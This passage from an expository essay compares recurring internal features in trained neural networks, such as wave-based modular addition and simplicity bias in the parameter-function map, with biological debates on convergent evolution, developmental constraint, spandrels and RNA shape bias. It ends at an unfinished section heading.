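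This is strong evidence for a common template, at least across the architectures trained. In many of these networks, replacing the neurons' activations with fitted waves left accuracy at 100%. But the template is broad enough that Clock and Pizza remain different ways of carrying it out. Much of the claim also follows once we know that the neurons follow waves, because a neuron that follows a wave and is active only when the wave is positive will automatically respond to a group of neighbours on a circle.

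Chughtai and colleagues had already proposed an even broader family. Their method of turning reorderings into matrices also applies to modular addition, where the matrices are rotations and each frequency is one way of choosing them. They found this method in networks trained on seven mathematical groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined, such as rotations or reorderings. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues later re-examined networks trained on reorderings and instead found circuits that sort the reorderings into subsets called cosets. So researchers disagree about which algorithm the networks share, even when they agree that the networks have something in common.

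### Why the networks use waves

A network could add modulo $p$ without waves, for instance by memorising every sum. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, explain the preference for waves by the margin, the gap between the score of the correct answer and that of the best wrong answer:

$$\text{margin} = \min_{a,b}\Big(h(a+b) - \max_{c \neq a+b} h(c)\Big)$$

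The sums are modulo $p$. A network can increase its margin just by making its weights larger, so margins are only fairly compared between networks whose weights have the same total size. The researchers proved that in a network with one hidden layer, the largest possible margin requires every neuron to use a single frequency and every frequency to appear in at least one neuron. They also constructed weights that get every sum right without this structure, but with a smaller margin.

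Training favours a large margin, meaning a wide gap between correct and wrong scores, if it includes a very small penalty on the size of the weights. The usual classification loss keeps falling as this gap grows. With the penalty, the best solution is the one with the widest gap for its weight size. Selection and constraint therefore act together. Periodic features lower the loss for a given weight size, but without the penalty, a network with another structure could get a similar loss by using larger weights.

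The theorem covers a simplified case in which the network has at least $4(p-1)$ neurons, each neuron squares its input, and training includes every possible sum. The penalty is unusual and is based on the cube of the size of each neuron's weights. In experiments, networks of this kind approached the predicted margin and developed the predicted waves. A network with ordinary ReLU neurons and a standard penalty developed similar waves.

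The theorem also predicts more frequencies than many networks use. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings use all the available frequencies, as the theorem requires. They also found that adding either learned embeddings or another layer reduces the number to a handful, but they don't know why. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) gives a partial account of training, in which a simplified network stays on a plateau, acquires one wave, and then reaches the next plateau. It too calls the precise reason that waves emerge an open question.

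### Why different runs use different frequencies

For addition modulo a prime such as 59, the task doesn't favor one frequency over another. If we multiply every number by 17 modulo 59, all the sums remain correct, because $17a + 17b = 17(a+b)$, but a wave with one frequency becomes a wave with another. A network that uses one set of frequencies therefore has an equally good counterpart that uses a different set. If neither the architecture nor the data distinguishes the labels, which set a network learns can depend only on the random starting weights and the random choice of training examples.

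When $p$ is not prime, some frequencies sort the numbers into exact groups. With $p = 66$, for example, a frequency of 11 takes only six different values, one for each remainder after division by 6. McCracken and colleagues found that all their architectures favoured such frequencies. Decimal text and long addition constrain the choice further by favouring particular periods in every model, which helps explain why periods 2, 5 and 10 recur in language models while the frequencies in small networks vary.

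The networks that combined reorderings of five objects also learned some representations more often than others. Over 50 seeds, Chughtai and colleagues found that the two most common were the one that records whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps and the standard representation, which uses four-by-four matrices. The networks never learned the representation with the largest matrices. However, they learned the standard representation more often than a version of it with some signs reversed, even though the reversed version performs better for the same total size of weights. A preference for the widest margin would not explain that difference.

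## How biologists explain recurring forms

Sharks, dolphins and the extinct marine reptiles called ichthyosaurs all have streamlined bodies, although sharks are fish and the other two descend from land animals. This is convergent evolution, the independent appearance of similar traits in separate lineages. Biologists have long disagreed about what causes it. In *Body-axis organization in tetrapods*, Figueirido, Serrano and colleagues (2022) distinguish an externalist explanation from an internalist one.

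On the externalist view, forms recur because natural selection favors the same best solution to the same problem. A streamlined body reduces drag, so fast swimmers tend to evolve one whatever their ancestry. On the internalist view, forms recur because embryonic development can produce only a limited range of variants, so separate lineages evolve from similar options.

The externalist explanation works best if good solutions are rare. *Quantification provides a conceptual basis for convergent evolution* (Speed and Arbuckle, 2016) gives the example of flight, which may be possible with only a few body types. Some workable designs may also have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits, which leaves even fewer options. The internalist explanation works best for related species, because they share many genes and build their bodies in similar ways. Two such species may evolve the same trait through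 separate mutations, even though the system that made those mutations likely to produce the trait is homologous, meaning that both species inherited it from a common ancestor.

The two explanations are compatible, since development determines which variants appear and selection determines which of them spread. Suppose long, thin limbs would be best for some animal, but its development can produce only limbs that are long and thick or short and thin. The population will evolve one of these, and we need both processes to explain why. Amundson, a philosopher of biology, notes that many people wonder why there is a conflict at all. The disagreement is mainly about how much each process narrows the outcome and which one biologists should consider first.

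David Wake, a biologist who worked on salamanders, asked in the title of a 1991 paper whether independent similarity was the result of natural selection or evidence of "design limitations". According to a passage that Speed and Arbuckle quote from Wake, independent similarity was so common among salamanders that biologists could not agree on a family tree. Every proposed tree required many traits to have evolved more than once or to have reverted to an earlier state.

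Counting such cases can't answer Wake's question, because both explanations predict that forms will recur. Some will also recur by chance, especially in groups with many species or when researchers compare many traits. Speed and Arbuckle suggest checking whether a trait recurs in very different environments. If it does, local conditions are unlikely to be the cause, but the trait could still be useful everywhere.

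### Biases and absolute limits

The standard definition of a developmental constraint comes from a 1985 paper by John Maynard Smith and colleagues, quoted in *The legacy and evolvability of Pere Alberch's ideas* (Nuño de la Rosa and Müller, 2024). It covers "biases on the production of variant phenotypes" and "limitations on phenotypic variability" when these are "caused by the structure, character, composition or dynamics of the developmental system". A phenotype is an organism's observable form or behaviour, as opposed to its genes.

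The difference between a bias and an absolute limit matters for what selection can achieve. If 99 of every 100 mutations that affect a snail's shell make it flatter and one makes it taller, development is biased towards flat shells. Selection for tall shells could still succeed, but it would have to wait longer for suitable mutations. If no mutation could make the shell taller, selection for height would fail however strong it was. (A bias of this kind can also exist in the rule that leads from genes to forms, if many more gene combinations produce one form than another.)

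Nuño de la Rosa and Müller trace another ambiguity in "constraint" through the debate. Some biologists mean a limit on what selection can achieve, and others mean a limit on the forms that development can generate. Amundson calls the first a constraint on adaptation and the second a constraint on form. A constraint on form can exist even if it never prevents an improvement, for example if the variants that development can't generate would all have been useless.

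Maynard Smith and his colleagues were themselves divided. They concluded that developmental constraints undoubtedly play a significant role in evolution, but urged extreme caution in attributing any particular trend to them.

### Spandrels

The best-known criticism of externalism is Gould and Lewontin's *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). St Mark's in Venice has a dome that rests on four rounded arches. Where two arches meet at a corner, they leave a tapering triangular space, which Gould and Lewontin call a spandrel. These spaces result from putting a dome on arches, and artists filled each one with a mosaic of an evangelist above a man pouring water. The figures fit so well that a visitor might think the spaces were built for them.

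Gould and Lewontin argue that biologists too often divide an organism into separate traits and look for a use that explains each one. If one proposed use is wrong, they look for another, and they seldom ask whether the trait arose as a by-product of something else.

One of their examples is an experiment on mountain bluebirds. A researcher placed a stuffed male near two nests while the resident male was away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The returning males were less aggressive each time. The researcher explained this as an adaptation, since a rival can no longer father the chicks once the eggs exist. But the males might have learned that the model was harmless. The researcher could have tested this by showing it to some males for the first time after the eggs were laid, but did not. Another group repeated the study with a related species, found no such behaviour,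 and proposed a further adaptive explanation for the difference.

Gould and Lewontin accept that selection is the most important cause of evolution, but they argue that a trait's present use may not be the reason it arose. They also point out that selection may leave several solutions open. Land snails of the genus *Cerion* that live on windy, rocky coasts in the West Indies usually have thick, white, squat shells, probably because of selection. But a growing shell can become white in at least two ways, thick in two and squat in three, and all 12 combinations occur in the Bahamas. Gould and Lewontin doubt that each island has the combination that works best there.

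Work by the palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher provides an example of a form that can recur without being useful. A pattern of diverging lines or chevrons recurs in molluscs and in brachiopods, a separate group of shelled animals, as raised ribs, grooves, colours or mineral deposits. In many clams the pattern can't be seen, because the animal lives buried or has an opaque outer layer over the colours. In a few species it is useful. One flattened clam has translucent triangles in its shell that let light through to the algae living inside it.

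Seilacher inferred that the pattern comes from the way these shells grow and that it later became useful in a few species. The variation between individuals supports this. The pattern varies much less in species where it has a plausible function than in species where it has none, as we would expect if selection controlled it only where it was useful. However, when Gould and Lewontin wrote, nobody had identified the growth process responsible, although simple computer simulations could produce similar patterns.

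### Whether spandrels exist

Critics attacked the architecture first. The triangles in St Mark's are strictly pendentives, curved surfaces that help to support the dome, whereas a spandrel is a flat space beside an arch. Steadman's *The spandrels of San Marco or rather the pendentives* describes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's claim that the builders could have used brackets or squinches, small arches across the corners of a square. If so, they chose pendentives from several options, perhaps for a purpose.

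Gould (1997), in *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype*, replied that he and Lewontin had described only the number and roughly triangular shape of the pendentives as by-products. Both follow from the design, whatever other functions the pendentives serve. He also extended the word "spandrel" to any space left over, and insisted on separating the cause of a trait's origin from its current use.

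This reply is more convincing about the number of triangles than about their shape. Squinches or brackets would also have come in fours, because a square has four corners, but they would not have left the same triangles, so the shape was inevitable only once the builders had chosen pendentives.

One of Gould's biological examples has the same limitation. As a snail's shell coils around an axis, it can leave a hollow along the middle, where some snails keep their eggs. The hollow is a by-product of coiling, but it isn't inevitable, because many shells coil too tightly to leave one.

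Olson (2019), in *Spandrels and trait delimitation*, goes further and denies that architectural constraint exists. He accepts the reasoning behind the idea, which is that selection needs variation to work on, so a trait that could not have been otherwise can't be an adaptation. He also credits Gould and Lewontin with encouraging biologists to study the limits of development. But he finds virtually no examples of spandrels in the forty years after their paper, and argues that what remains of the spandrel metaphor is the problem of how to divide an organism into traits.

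Gould and Lewontin used the human chin as an example of a supposed trait that is really the result of two regions of the jaw growing at different rates. If those regions evolved separately but the chin itself did not, it would be a mistake to ask what the chin is for.

von Cramon-Taubadel, Scott and colleagues (2026), in *Is the human chin a spandrel?*, tested this with 532 skulls and their matching lower jaws from humans and other apes. They estimated the measurements of extinct ancestors from a family tree, then checked whether the changes along each branch were larger than random drift would produce. On the branch from the last common ancestor with chimpanzees to modern humans, they were. The remaining question was which traits selection had acted on, because traits that vary together also tend to evolve together. The researchers estimated the selection on each trait as

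$$\beta = W^{-1}(z_{\text{descendant}} - z_{\text{ancestor}})$$

where $z$ is the list of average measurements and $W$ records how much the traits vary and how strongly they are correlated. For example, suppose two traits each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. If the first increased by 1 and the second by 0.5, the formula gives $\beta = (1, 0)$. Selection on the first trait explains both changes, so the change in the second is a by-product. If the second had increased by only 0.2, $\beta$ would be $(1.2, -0.4)$, which means that the second trait increased even though selection was acting to reduce it.

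Of nine measurements related to the chin, three showed direct selection, and the other six showed either no selection or a change opposite to the direction of selection. The researchers conclude that the chin is largely a by-product of selection for smaller front teeth and of changes in the skull connected with walking upright. The chin is therefore a good candidate for a spandrel in the sense of a by-product, but not an inevitable by-product. The result depends on correlations between traits in living apes being a good guide to the genetic correlations in their ancestors.

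By-products can also be useful. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (2025) presents a mathematical model of human evolution in which the brain expands as a by-product of selection on the number of mature ovarian follicles. In the model, larger brains are beneficial at first and become slightly harmful only later.

### Which toes disappear

Many frogs and salamanders have evolved feet with fewer toes. Pere Alberch and Emily Gale studied this recurring form and could test its developmental cause directly. Frogs tend to lose the first toe, which corresponds to the human big toe, while salamanders tend to lose the fifth and fourth, on the opposite side of the foot.

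According to Nuño de la Rosa and Müller, Alberch and Gale treated the limb buds of embryos with colchicine, a chemical that stops cells from dividing, so the limbs had fewer cells to grow from. Treated frogs tended to lose the first toe, and treated salamanders the fifth and fourth. These were the same toes that had disappeared repeatedly in the evolution of each group. The loss of individual toe bones also largely matched the evolutionary pattern, though less closely.

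Alberch and Gale argued that frogs and salamanders lose different toes because their toes form in different orders. In both groups, the last toes to form are the first to disappear when there are too few cells. Many kinds of mutation could therefore remove the same toes within each group, provided they reduced the number of cells.

The treated embryos hadn't been selected for missing toes, so the pattern can be explained without assuming that losing a particular toe was an advantage. But selection could still have started the loss of toes, for example by favouring smaller animals with smaller limbs, with development determining which toes disappeared.

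Frietson Galis and colleagues objected that toes are lost in evolution because the embryo begins to form them and then destroys them. They also argued that most vertebrates keep five digits because the genes involved affect other parts of the body, so changing them would do harm. Nuño de la Rosa and Müller reply that this may explain why toe numbers seldom change, but not why frogs and salamanders lose toes from opposite sides. They add that a toe might begin to form and then stop growing because it had too few cells, which would fit Alberch and Gale's explanation.

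Alberch also looked for developmental constraints in birth defects. Conjoined twins, one-eyed embryos and extra digits take similar forms in different species, although selection acts strongly against most of them. Usefulness can't explain this regularity, so it is good evidence that development produces some forms more readily than others. It is weaker evidence that these biases shape successful species, since Alberch did not think such severe defects were likely to give rise to new species.

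### Selecting against a supposed constraint

Dennett thinks biologists should look for adaptations first. He compares the problem to playing chess against someone who has secretly agreed not to make certain moves. We can discover the restriction only by working out the best moves and noticing which ones our opponent never makes. Likewise, he argues, biologists should assume that an organism is well designed until they find clear evidence that it isn't.

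*Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution* (Fitch, 2012) gives two reasons to reject the comparison with chess. We know that a chess player wants to win, but biologists are often still trying to find out a trait's function. Biologists can also study embryos directly, so they don't have to infer every restriction from the outcome.

Artificial selection is an even more direct test. When a form is missing from nature, a breeder can try to produce it by protecting and favouring it. The breeder should succeed if the form is missing because it is harmful, and fail if development can't generate it.

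The African butterfly *Bicyclus anynana* has two eyespots on each forewing. They develop in the same way and tend to vary together, so a butterfly with a large front eyespot usually has a large rear one too. This suggested that it would be difficult to enlarge one while shrinking the other. In an experiment published in 2002, Patrícia Beldade, Paul Brakefield and colleagues tested this by breeding from butterflies with relatively large front eyespots and small rear ones, and in other lines they did the reverse. Both combinations responded clearly to selection, as Salazar-Ciudad reports in *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?* (2021). Beldade and colleagues took this as evidence that selection, not an internal constraint, was the main influence on the patterns found in nature.

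In 2008, Cerisse Allen, Beldade, Brakefield and a colleague reported a different result for colour. Each eyespot has a black disc inside a gold ring, and the proportions of black and gold in the two eyespots are also correlated. Selection quickly made both eyespots more black or both more gold. But when the researchers tried to make one more black and the other more gold, they did not evolve independently.

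Eyespot size and colour had similar patterns of variation at the start, so those patterns alone could not have predicted the difference. Allen and colleagues attribute the difference to how eyespots develop. Cells at the centre of each eyespot produce a signal that spreads outwards, and the surrounding cells make different pigments depending on how much of it they receive. Size depends on the strength of the signal, which can differ between the two eyespots, while colour depends on how the wing tissue responds to the signal, which is the same for both. Across related species, eyespot size also varies more independently than eyespot colour.

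The experiments are strong evidence because the researchers' method succeeded with one trait and failed with another in the same butterfly species. But they don't establish that the colour combination is impossible. A captive population contains only some of the mutations that could occur, and a rare one missing from it might let the two eyespots respond differently to the signal. There may also have been a bias affecting size, but the experiments show that selection could overcome it, at least when people applied selection strongly and consistently.

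### Biased compared with what?

Salazar-Ciudad objects to the way both sides describe such results. To call something biased, we need to know what it would be like without the bias. The term "developmental bias" implicitly compares real organisms with ones that can vary equally easily in every direction. He calls this the isotropic expectation and argues that no real organism could meet it.

Salazar-Ciudad thinks it is misleading to describe development as restricting shapes that would otherwise exist, because without development there would be no shape at all. He reasons that a body changes shape only if its cells do something, such as divide, contract or die. In one of his simulations, a signal from one edge of a flat sheet of cells makes the cells contract, so the sheet bends. Changing the strength of the existing interactions can alter how much the sheet bends overall, or how quickly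 the bend fades with distance from the edge, but it can't make the sheet bend most at some distance from the edge. That would require a different network of interactions, which would take several much rarer mutations.

He argues that development helps explain the successful eyespot experiment as much as the failed one. Selection could change the sizes independently only because development could produce butterflies whose eyespots differed in size. He would ask which variants each kind of development produces, rather than whether development constrains evolution.

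This is a fair criticism of any argument that treats every missing form as evidence of a constraint. We can imagine endless forms, and the absence of most of them needs no special explanation. But the criticism applies less to the best experiments, which compare real traits or groups with each other rather than with an imaginary organism that varies equally in all directions. Alberch and Gale compared frogs with salamanders, and the butterfly researchers compared size with colour. We can say that one trait or group varies more readily in some direction than another does without knowing what unbiased variation would look like.

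Salazar-Ciudad himself points to David Raup's work on mollusc shells as a better baseline. Raup used a simple mathematical model of how shells grow to work out which shapes were possible, then asked why some of them don't occur in nature. If the model is right, development can produce the missing shapes, so something else must explain their absence. Perhaps they work badly, or no lineage happened to evolve them.

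Figueirido and colleagues propose to separate these possibilities in land vertebrates that returned to the sea by measuring how well each form would perform. The number of vertebrae, their lengths, and their division between neck, trunk and tail reflect three developmental processes, and these traits can all be measured in fossils. Computer simulations of flowing water can then estimate how efficiently a body of a given shape would swim. If separate lineages converged on the most efficient of the possible shapes, that would be evidence for selection. If they converged on mediocre shapes and better ones never appeared, a limit on development would be more plausible, although the lineages might also have needed their bodies for something other than efficient swimming.

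Fossils show that development can produce a similar form in several ways. Some plesiosaurs had long necks because their embryos formed more vertebrae, while some extinct marine crocodiles had them because more of the existing vertebrae developed as neck vertebrae. In *Tanystropheus*, another extinct reptile, the individual neck vertebrae grew longer. Long necks therefore can't recur only because development has few ways to produce them, but this doesn't show that all these animals used them for the same purpose.

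## Solutions that occupy more of the space of weights

Developmental bias can arise simply because far more gene combinations lead to one form than to another. Random mutations will then usually produce the common form first, and a population may settle on it before a better one appears. The same argument applies to a neural network if far more settings of its weights produce one function than another.

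Biologists call an organism's genetic sequence its genotype, and the rule that assigns a phenotype to each genotype is the genotype-phenotype map. If $N_p$ of the $N_G$ possible genotypes produce phenotype $p$, its frequency is $F_p = N_p/N_G$. Someone who picked genotypes at random would need $1/F_p$ attempts on average to find $p$. Evolution instead makes small changes to existing genotypes and keeps those that do well, so $F_p$ might be a poor predictor of what evolves.

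### The arrival of the frequent

*The arrival of the frequent* (Schaper and Louis, 2014) studies this with a simulated population of $N$ individuals, each with a genetic sequence of $L$ letters. Each generation, the simulation picks $N$ parents at random, favouring fitter ones, and gives each parent one offspring. Each letter of the offspring's sequence then changes with a small probability $\mu$.

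Suppose everyone has phenotype $q$, and let $\phi_{pq}$ be the chance that a mutation turns $q$ into $p$, averaged over all the genotypes for $q$. The population then produces about $NL\mu\phi_{pq}$ individuals with phenotype $p$ per generation, so the median wait for the first one is

$$T_p = \frac{\ln 2}{N L \mu\, \phi_{pq}}$$

This holds if the population is genetically diverse. If nearly all individuals have the same genotype, the wait can be longer, but it is still inversely proportional to $\phi_{pq}$. In a map that assigns phenotypes to genotypes at random, $\phi_{pq}$ roughly equals $F_p$, so a phenotype that is a thousand times as common as another takes about a thousandth as long to appear.

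Schaper and Louis also tested a more realistic map, in which the genotypes are RNA sequences. RNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units, called bases, and it folds as some bases pair with others. The pattern of pairs, which software can predict, is the phenotype. The roughly 1.1 trillion sequences of 20 bases fold into only 11,219 structures. When the simulated population started from one common structure, the most frequent alternatives appeared in about 1,000 generations. After two billion generations, more than 42% of the structures within one mutation of the starting structure had still not appeared.

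Overall frequency only roughly predicted which structures appeared. Almost a quarter of the other structures could not be reached from the starting structure by a single mutation, including some that were common overall.

Schaper and Louis tested whether selection could make up for rarity in a simulated population of 1,000, where either of two structures would improve fitness. About 67 in every 1,000 mutations led to the first structure and 1.5 to the second, so the first arose about 45 times as often. Neither could mutate directly into the other. A new beneficial variant often dies out by chance while it is still rare, and its probability of surviving is roughly proportional to its advantage. By this estimate, the second structure would need about 45 times the advantage of the first to be equally likely to take over. The first usually took over even when the second was much fitter.

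Common phenotypes can also win because they are robust. At high mutation rates, a fit but fragile phenotype keeps producing worse offspring and may lose to a less fit phenotype that mutations rarely change. This effect requires the two phenotypes to compete, whereas in the arrival of the frequent, the fitter phenotype may never appear.

### RNA shapes in nature

Cells use many RNA molecules whose function depends on how they fold, so the argument can be tested against real evolution. In *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*, Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues (2021) compared natural RNA from a public database with one to five million random sequences of each length. They used the same software to predict how both sets fold, then reduced each structure to a coarse shape that ignores details such as the exact number of paired bases.

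The last column below compares how often each shape occurs in nature and among the random sequences. Shapes are described in finer detail for the two shortest lengths, so more shapes are possible.

| Length in bases | Possible shapes (estimate) | Shapes in nature | Natural shapes found at random | Correlation of frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 thousand | 18 | 18 | 0.92 |
| 55 | 10 million | 63 | 63 | 0.93 |
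| 70 | 1 million | 16 | 16 | 0.94 |
| 85 | 100 million | 25 | 24 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 1 billion | 35 | 35 | 0.95 |
| 126 | 1 trillion | 68 | 68 | 0.92 |

The random sequences produced 224 of the 225 natural shapes, although nature uses only a tiny fraction of the possible shapes. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (Martin, Camargo and Louis, 2024) reports that, for sequences of length 126, the 68 natural shapes are among the 96 that random sequences produce most often.

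Selection still matters, because a random sequence would rarely do a particular job in a cell. Dingle and colleagues suggest that once a good enough shape appears, selection mostly refines the sequence without changing the shape.

Using the same software on both sets could have created some of the agreement, but the results were similar with a second database, whose structures come from comparing related sequences. Dingle and colleagues removed identical sequences but apparently not closely related ones, so a shape could have a high count partly because many species inherited it. That would affect the correlations more than the finding that natural shapes come from the common end of the range.

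The same bias could explain some cases of convergent evolution. When researchers start with random RNA and select molecules that can do some task, such as cutting themselves, the same structures often emerge in separate experiments. Dingle and colleagues propose that selection produces the function, but that several structures could in principle perform it, and the bias explains why the same ones keep appearing. This is plausible, but they did not test whether rarer structures would work as well. They also acknowledge that common structures differ from rare ones in ways that may be useful, such as being more robust to mutation.

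Dingle and colleagues contrast the bias in RNA shapes with the five digits of land vertebrates' limbs. Five may be standard because an early ancestor happened to develop that way and its descendants inherited the same developmental system. If evolution started again, the usual number might be different. The bias in RNA comes from how sequences fold, so the researchers expect much the same shapes to appear in any rerun.

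### Biomorphs

RNA folding is a very simple kind of development. Martin and colleagues looked for the same effect in biomorphs, which are branching line drawings that the biologist Richard Dawkins invented to show the power of selection. A short program builds each drawing from nine whole numbers, which act as genes. Dawkins could steer the drawings towards a desired shape by repeatedly choosing among mutated versions.

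Martin and colleagues ran the program on all 46,118,408 combinations of genes within a fixed range and got about 9.8 million distinct drawings. About nine million of these came from only two genotypes each, while some simple drawings came from about 100,000. Much of the difference is due to one gene that sets the number of drawing stages. A drawing with few stages ignores some of the other genes, and each ignored gene can take any of its seven values without changing the drawing, so three ignored genes multiply the number of genotypes that produce it by 343. But simple drawings were still more common when the researchers held the number of stages fixed.

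They then simulated 2,000 biomorphs for 100,000 generations without selection. A common drawing averaged about seven copies per generation, a less common one appeared about once every 28 generations, and a rare one appeared twice in the whole run. They also ran simulations with selection, in which one drawing was fitter and another was easier to reach by mutation. The more accessible drawing took over first across a range of fitness values.

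Most of the biomorphs in Dawkins's book are complex and probably have very few genotypes each. There is no bias among drawings that have two genotypes each. The bias can therefore explain why simple forms are more likely to evolve than complex ones, but not which complex form evolves.

*Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (2025) notes that how much such biases steer real evolution is still an active research question. This is hard to settle partly because the number of genotypes for a phenotype doesn't tell us how easily a population can reach them. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a path of mutations that never lowers fitness exists between two phenotypes from how likely a population is to take such a path. It argues that the usual measures of a landscape's shape, such as its number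 of fitness peaks, are not generally good guides to whether a population will reach the highest peaks.

### A bias and a limit in one artificial neuron

The corresponding map for a neural network leads from weights to functions, and for a single artificial neuron we can work it out completely. Let the neuron have two inputs, each 0 or 1, and let it output 1 if

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b > 0$$

and 0 otherwise. If $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. There are 16 possible functions, because each of the four input pairs can give either output.

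| Function | Settings that produce it |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 12 |
| Always 1 | 4 |
| Eleven others, including AND and OR | 1 each |
| NAND, XOR and XNOR | 0 |

AND outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and NAND outputs the opposite. XOR outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1, and XNOR outputs the opposite.

In this small map, a random setting is 12 times as likely to output 0 for every input as to compute AND. Despite this bias, a search that tries enough settings will eventually find AND. No search can find NAND, XOR or XNOR. For NAND, the limit comes from the range of values, since $w_1 = w_2 = -1$ with $b = 2$ would compute it. No values would compute XOR. The neuron would have to be on when only one input is 1, so $w_1 + b$ and $w_2 + b$ would both be above zero, and so would their sum, $w_1 + w_2 + 2b$. It would also have to be off when neither input is 1 and when both are, so $b$ and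 $w_1 + w_2 + b$ would both be at most zero. But these also add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2b$, which can't be both above zero and at most zero. A network with a hidden layer can compute XOR, so this limit comes from the architecture.

A bias matters most when several functions fit the training data. Suppose there are two training examples, (0, 0) and (0, 1), both with correct output 0. Fifteen of the 27 settings get both right, and 12 of these always output 0. Of the other three, one computes AND, one copies the first input, and one outputs 1 only for (1, 0). All four functions fit the data, but a setting chosen at random from the 15 has an 80% chance of being one that always outputs 0.

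### The parameter-function map

The rule that assigns a function to each setting of a network's weights is its parameter-function map. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied it in a network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one output. There are $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, possible functions of seven such inputs, and the network can express almost all of them. The researchers drew up to ten billion random settings and counted how often each function appeared. The function in place $r$ on the resulting list had a probability of about

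$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r\,\ln(2^{128})} \approx \frac{0.011}{r}$$

The most common function therefore takes up about 1% of all settings. If every function were equally common, its share would be about $3 \times 10^{-39}$. Drawing the weights from a different distribution hardly changed this pattern.

The common functions were also simple. Martin and colleagues explain why with the example of someone typing at random. Typing "01" 500 times in a row is astronomically unlikely, but typing a 21-character program that prints the same text is much less so. If a network's weights act like a program, functions with short descriptions should appear more often. Valle Pérez and colleagues express this as an upper limit on the probability of a function $f$:

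$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

Here $K(f)$ estimates the length of the function's shortest description, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the map. The argument behind this formula shows that any bias in a map will favour simple outcomes, but it doesn't prove that a map has a bias. A simple function can still be rare, since the formula sets only an upper limit.

Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that a bias toward simple functions is the main reason large networks do well on new data. A large network can represent vast numbers of functions that fit its training examples but fail on everything else. However, simple functions take up far more of the space of weights, and real tasks tend to have simple structure. Their small network did poorly on new inputs when the correct function was complex, as this explanation implies.

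### Whether gradient descent finds functions in proportion to their volume

This explanation assumes that stochastic gradient descent reaches each perfect fit roughly as often as random sampling would. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the assumption by training a network a million times to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Each run stopped when the network classified all 10,000 training images correctly. They then recorded how it labelled 100 new images and treated each distinct set of 100 labels as a separate function, so there were about $10^{30}$ possible functions.

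Random weights almost never fit 10,000 images, so instead of drawing weights and keeping the ones that worked, the researchers used a Gaussian process. This statistical model gives the probability that an infinitely wide network would produce each set of labels if its weights were drawn at random from those that fit the training data.

The same few dozen sets of labels accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. Their probabilities under the two methods usually differed by less than a factor of ten. In total, 913 sets appeared under both methods, making up 97.7% of the trained networks' results and 99.96% of the random ones. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with convolutional networks and LSTMs, with several optimisers, and on film reviews and pictures of clothing.

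The 913 matching functions are weaker evidence than their number might suggest. Networks of both kinds misclassified only about two of the 100 images on average, and Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images were roughly independent. The two methods may therefore agree largely because they tend to misclassify the same images. Mingard and colleagues also cite Wenzel and co-workers, who found larger differences when they sampled networks of finite width.

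The match was much weaker when 20% of the training labels were random. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the random networks' probability but only 24.3% of the trained networks' results. Mingard and colleagues attribute this to a weaker bias. When the data have clear structure, a few functions take up so much more of the space of weights than the rest that the details of the search hardly matter, but with partly random labels the differences in volume are too small to outweigh those details.

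The optimiser had some effect even with correct labels. With Adam, the average error on new images rose from 1.13% to 2.67% as the batch size increased from 32 to 512. A model of gradient descent with infinitely small steps missed functions that accounted for about a third of the results of ordinary gradient descent, and Mingard and colleagues suggest that the step size may be the reason. So on easy tasks, the volume of weight space a function occupies seems to roughly determine whether a network learns it, but implicit regularisation still affects which of these functions it learns more often.

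By the definitions used here, the effect of volume is a constraint of training. All these functions classify the training images perfectly, so accuracy on those images can't explain why networks label new images one way rather than another. Tests by other groups would strengthen the evidence, because the five main RNA, biomorph and network studies described here all share a co-author, the physicist Ard Louis.

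### From functions to features

Mingard and colleagues' results are about which function a network learns, while recurring features are about how the network computes it. Even the single artificial neuron can compute the same function in different ways. In two of the 12 settings that always output 0, both weights are zero, so the inputs don't affect the sum inside the neuron. In the other ten, at least one input changes the sum.

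In RNA, a sequence determines a structure, and the structure makes a function possible. Dingle and colleagues found a bias in the structures. In networks, weights determine internal features, which in turn produce a function, but Valle Pérez, Mingard and their colleagues measured only the functions, not the features that correspond to RNA structures.

The argument from volume could apply to features too. In the small network that multiplies its input by 6, any two weights whose product is 6 are equally good. If we draw the weights from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and keep only the pairs that work, about 70% have a first weight between 2 and 3 in size, so most of these networks have similar hidden activations, up to a change of sign. If we draw the weights evenly from the range −10 to 10, the share falls to about 14%. The distribution of weights has a large effect on which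 internal solutions are common in this example, although it hardly affected which functions were common in Valle Pérez and colleagues' experiment.

A direct test would be to collect networks with random weights that all compute the same function, then check whether they share the features of networks trained to compute it. The seven-input network is a practical place to start. By the formula above, its thousandth most common function should appear about 110,000 times in ten billion random settings of the weights, which is plenty for comparing hidden layers. If a feature were equally common in the random and trained networks, its share of the space of weights would be enough to explain it. If it were much more common in the trained networks, the route that training takes through that space would be a more likely cause.

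For realistic tasks, researchers would need a way to sample finite networks that fit the training data, because the Gaussian process gives probabilities only for outputs. They would also have to measure the loss of networks with and without the feature. Two networks can label every image identically but differ in loss, for instance if one is more confident, so a feature that is common among networks with the same labels could recur because it lowers the loss.

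## Whether the biological argument transfers to gradient training

We have to decide what corresponds to selection and what corresponds to development before we can apply biologists' arguments about them to neural networks. Training could correspond to evolution, with low loss in place of high fitness. It could also correspond to development, with researchers selecting which designs to keep. "Constraint" means something different in each case.

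### Training as evolution

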